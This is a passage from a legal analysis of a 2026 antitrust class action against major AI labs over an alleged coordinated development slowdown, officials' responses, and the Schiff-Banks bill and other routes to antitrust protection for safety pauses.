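Four users filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California on Friday 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. The Tribune's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face federal antitrust lawsuit* names the plaintiffs as Cheyenne Hunt, a lawyer; Charles Buist and Nick Spetsas, attorneys in Florida; and Christine Bullock, a Californian. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

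The plaintiffs claim that the companies broke the Sherman Act by agreeing to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, and that the slowdown makes a paid subscription worth less. They say the executives reached the agreement largely through their public statements on 12 September and had been working toward it since the July statement. Hunt also alleges that the companies had been meeting privately since July, and that their deal relieved pressure on Congress to pass binding rules.

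According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to the "shortcut" of replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Antitrust law generally protects such joint lobbying.

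The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case is probably proof of an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), an antitrust complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel behavior alone is not enough. Three executives who publicly welcome a competitor's essay may not have promised anything. Amodei's words suggest that he thought the legally difficult coordination was still to come. The plaintiffs' case will be much stronger if they obtain records of private meetings in which the companies agreed on what each would do.

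The plaintiffs would also have to prove a loss, which means comparing today's chatbots with better ones that nobody released. But even a small loss per person could make a class action dangerous for the companies. If ten million subscribers each lost $5, triple damages would raise the total from $50 million to $150 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from one company.

News reports do not mention either side relying on the Act. It would be of little help to the defendants, because a mere understanding to slow down is not joint research. Its limit on damages would probably also have come too late, since the plaintiffs sued within a week of the essay.

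The court has dealt with procedure so far. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and to invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused the separation (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

Some of the same companies are also being sued for not slowing down. On 12 November nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Atkins 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). A company that stops because a judge orders it to has not conspired with anyone, but the companies would be at greater antitrust risk if they settled by promising the nonprofits, and in effect each other, to stop at the same time.

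### The replies to Amodei

Officials and former officials responded within days, mostly with skepticism, and Mondaq collects their main statements. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading labs might use both to keep competitors out. A pause among the leading labs would by itself help smaller companies catch up, so his worry makes more sense if the labs first agree on rules that suit them and the government then imposes those rules on everyone. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies shared his concern.

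Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing law already covers dangerous or defective products and has no exemption for AI. Kanter said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". Both assume that each lab can be careful even if its competitors are not, which the signatories of the July statement doubted. Product liability also works best when the harm is small enough for the company to pay for it.

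Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's Antitrust Division, also thought the existing rules could accommodate safety work. He promised to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern, and the DOJ was reportedly considering new guidance. President Trump, however, called the idea that AI will take over the world or destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

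Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

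These critics and Amodei were partly discussing different things. He publicly asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Kanter and Woodward's statements that legitimate safety work is already lawful support OpenAI's view that its current talks need no waiver. Neither said that competitors may agree to limit how fast they develop their products, which Amodei thought would need help.

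Officials also could not grant a complete waiver, because the DOJ and the FTC can decline to sue but cannot stop subscribers or states from suing. It is also doubtful that government mediation would protect against antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and tacitly approved their scheme to support gasoline prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had established another way to obtain approval.

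### The Schiff-Banks bill, clause by clause

Congress can grant an exemption that binds everyone. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would grant one for two kinds of conduct. Its sponsors took their approach from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

**Which risks count.** Section 2 lists six "covered" risks from AI:

- theft, copying or threatening use by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran;
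- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system;
- autonomous self-improvement that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
- vulnerability to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

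A pause over lost jobs, or over harm to the mental health of chatbot users, would not qualify.

Section 3(a)(1) would let companies exchange information and assistance about a covered risk in good faith, including the data on suspected copiers that the Frontier Model Forum's members have hesitated to discuss. The clause would not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information.

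Section 3(a)(2) would let companies agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need approval, and the sponsors set no waiting period or limit on how long the restriction could last.

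**Proof.** Section 3(c) requires a company that is sued to show that it probably acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill defines that phrase to allow an insubstantial part of the conduct to have another purpose. A plaintiff would search internal messages for signs that a lab also welcomed the savings on computing or the chance to catch up with a partner.

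Under Section 3(b), companies that receive information or help must use it only for security purposes and must have reasonable internal controls against other uses.

**Secrecy.** The DOJ could use a notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction, and could not release it under the Freedom of Information Act. Nobody would publish a summary, so customers might never learn that the labs had agreed to a pause. By contrast, members' names appear in the Federal Register under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

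**Injunctions.** Section 4 would let the Attorney General stop a pause if the companies cannot prove their purpose, or if the pause is likely to increase the covered risks overall. The covered risks include Chinese development, so an Attorney General could argue that an American pause helps Chinese labs catch up.

The bill would give labs much stronger protection against private suits than the Act does. Suppose that three labs send a notice, then delay a model for three months because it gives real help with biological weapons, and the delay costs their customers $100 million. The labs would owe nothing if they proved that this was their purpose, but $300 million if they failed to prove it and lost the case. They would have to prove their purpose at trial, probably after giving the plaintiffs full access to their documents, and the bill gives them no right to recover legal fees. If the Act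 covered pauses, the labs would owe $100 million plus interest whenever they lost, but they would not have to prove their purpose.

The exemption also covers suits under state antitrust law. The sponsors took their definition of antitrust laws from the 2015 statute, which includes state laws that are consistent with federal law. They added that state laws are consistent to the extent they do not conflict, apparently to keep a plaintiff from avoiding the exemption by suing under a stricter state law.

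The Just Security article, written by people who advised the sponsors on the bill, calls abuse highly unlikely because of the burden of proof and the DOJ's power to seek an injunction. But the text has at least one gap that bears on Ferguson's worry. The ban on boycotts and market division applies to the clause on sharing information, not the clause on pausing. Labs that agreed to close the accounts of suspected copiers might therefore describe this as limiting the "use" of AI and send a notice. They would still have to prove their exclusive purpose, but a start-up they wrongly cut off would face a harder case than it would today. Congress could fix this by applying the same ban to both clauses.

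### Guidance, review letters and a change to the Act

Agency guidance would be quicker than legislation. The model is the joint statement of April 2014, in which the DOJ and the FTC told companies that antitrust law should not stop them from sharing technical information about cyber threats. Congress still legislated 20 months later, because the statement did not bind private plaintiffs or states. Mondaq notes that judges may nevertheless find such guidance persuasive. The 2014 statement did not cover the pace of development or the timing of releases, so the agencies would have to write new guidance on pauses. Felstead wants them to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies can also withdraw guidance, as they did in 2024.

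A DOJ business review letter covers one specific plan, and the FTC offers similar advisory opinions. A letter would give labs a clearer answer than general guidance, and the DOJ could set conditions. But the process often takes months, according to Just Security, and one of the Chamber's contributors asked for "prompt (!)" replies. A letter also does not bind private plaintiffs, as the founders of MCC, the Texas research company, learned in 1983. The DOJ would be unlikely to approve a plan that it considers illegal per se, so a letter would be most useful for a short delay tied to joint testing.

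Congress could instead amend the Act to cover pauses. It would have to add a new purpose to the definition and an exception to each of the three exclusions that now block them. Courts would then have to judge pauses under the rule of reason, and labs that filed would owe only actual damages under federal and state law if they lost. But the labs could still lose under *Professional Engineers* unless Congress also told courts to count a reduction in catastrophic risk as a benefit. Without that instruction, the amendment would mostly reduce the damages labs would owe.

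Felstead says the cleanest solution is a legal duty to stop, though he thinks it is the least likely in the near term. If a statute required every developer to halt when a model crossed a defined threshold, the labs would be obeying the law instead of agreeing with each other. Ferguson's objection would then apply only to how the threshold was written. One of the Chamber's contributors also preferred regulation to an exemption, and the subscribers' lead lawyer wants the government to set safeguards openly.

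| Route | Does it cover a pause? | Effect on DOJ and FTC cases | Effect on private and state suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act as it stands | No | None | None |
| The Act, amended for pauses | Yes, if Congress rewrites the exclusions | Guarantees the rule of reason | Guarantees the rule of reason; actual damages if the labs file |
| Schiff-Banks bill | Yes, for six listed risks and after written notice | Complete defense if the labs prove their purpose, but the DOJ can stop a pause that adds to the risks | Complete defense on the same proof; treble damages if it fails |
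| Agency guidance | Only if the agencies include pauses | The agencies are unlikely to sue over conduct that follows it | Not binding, though judges may find it persuasive |
| Business review letter | Only the plan that the DOJ reviews | The DOJ states whether it intends to sue | Not binding |
| Legal duty to stop | Yes | No agreement to challenge | No agreement to challenge |
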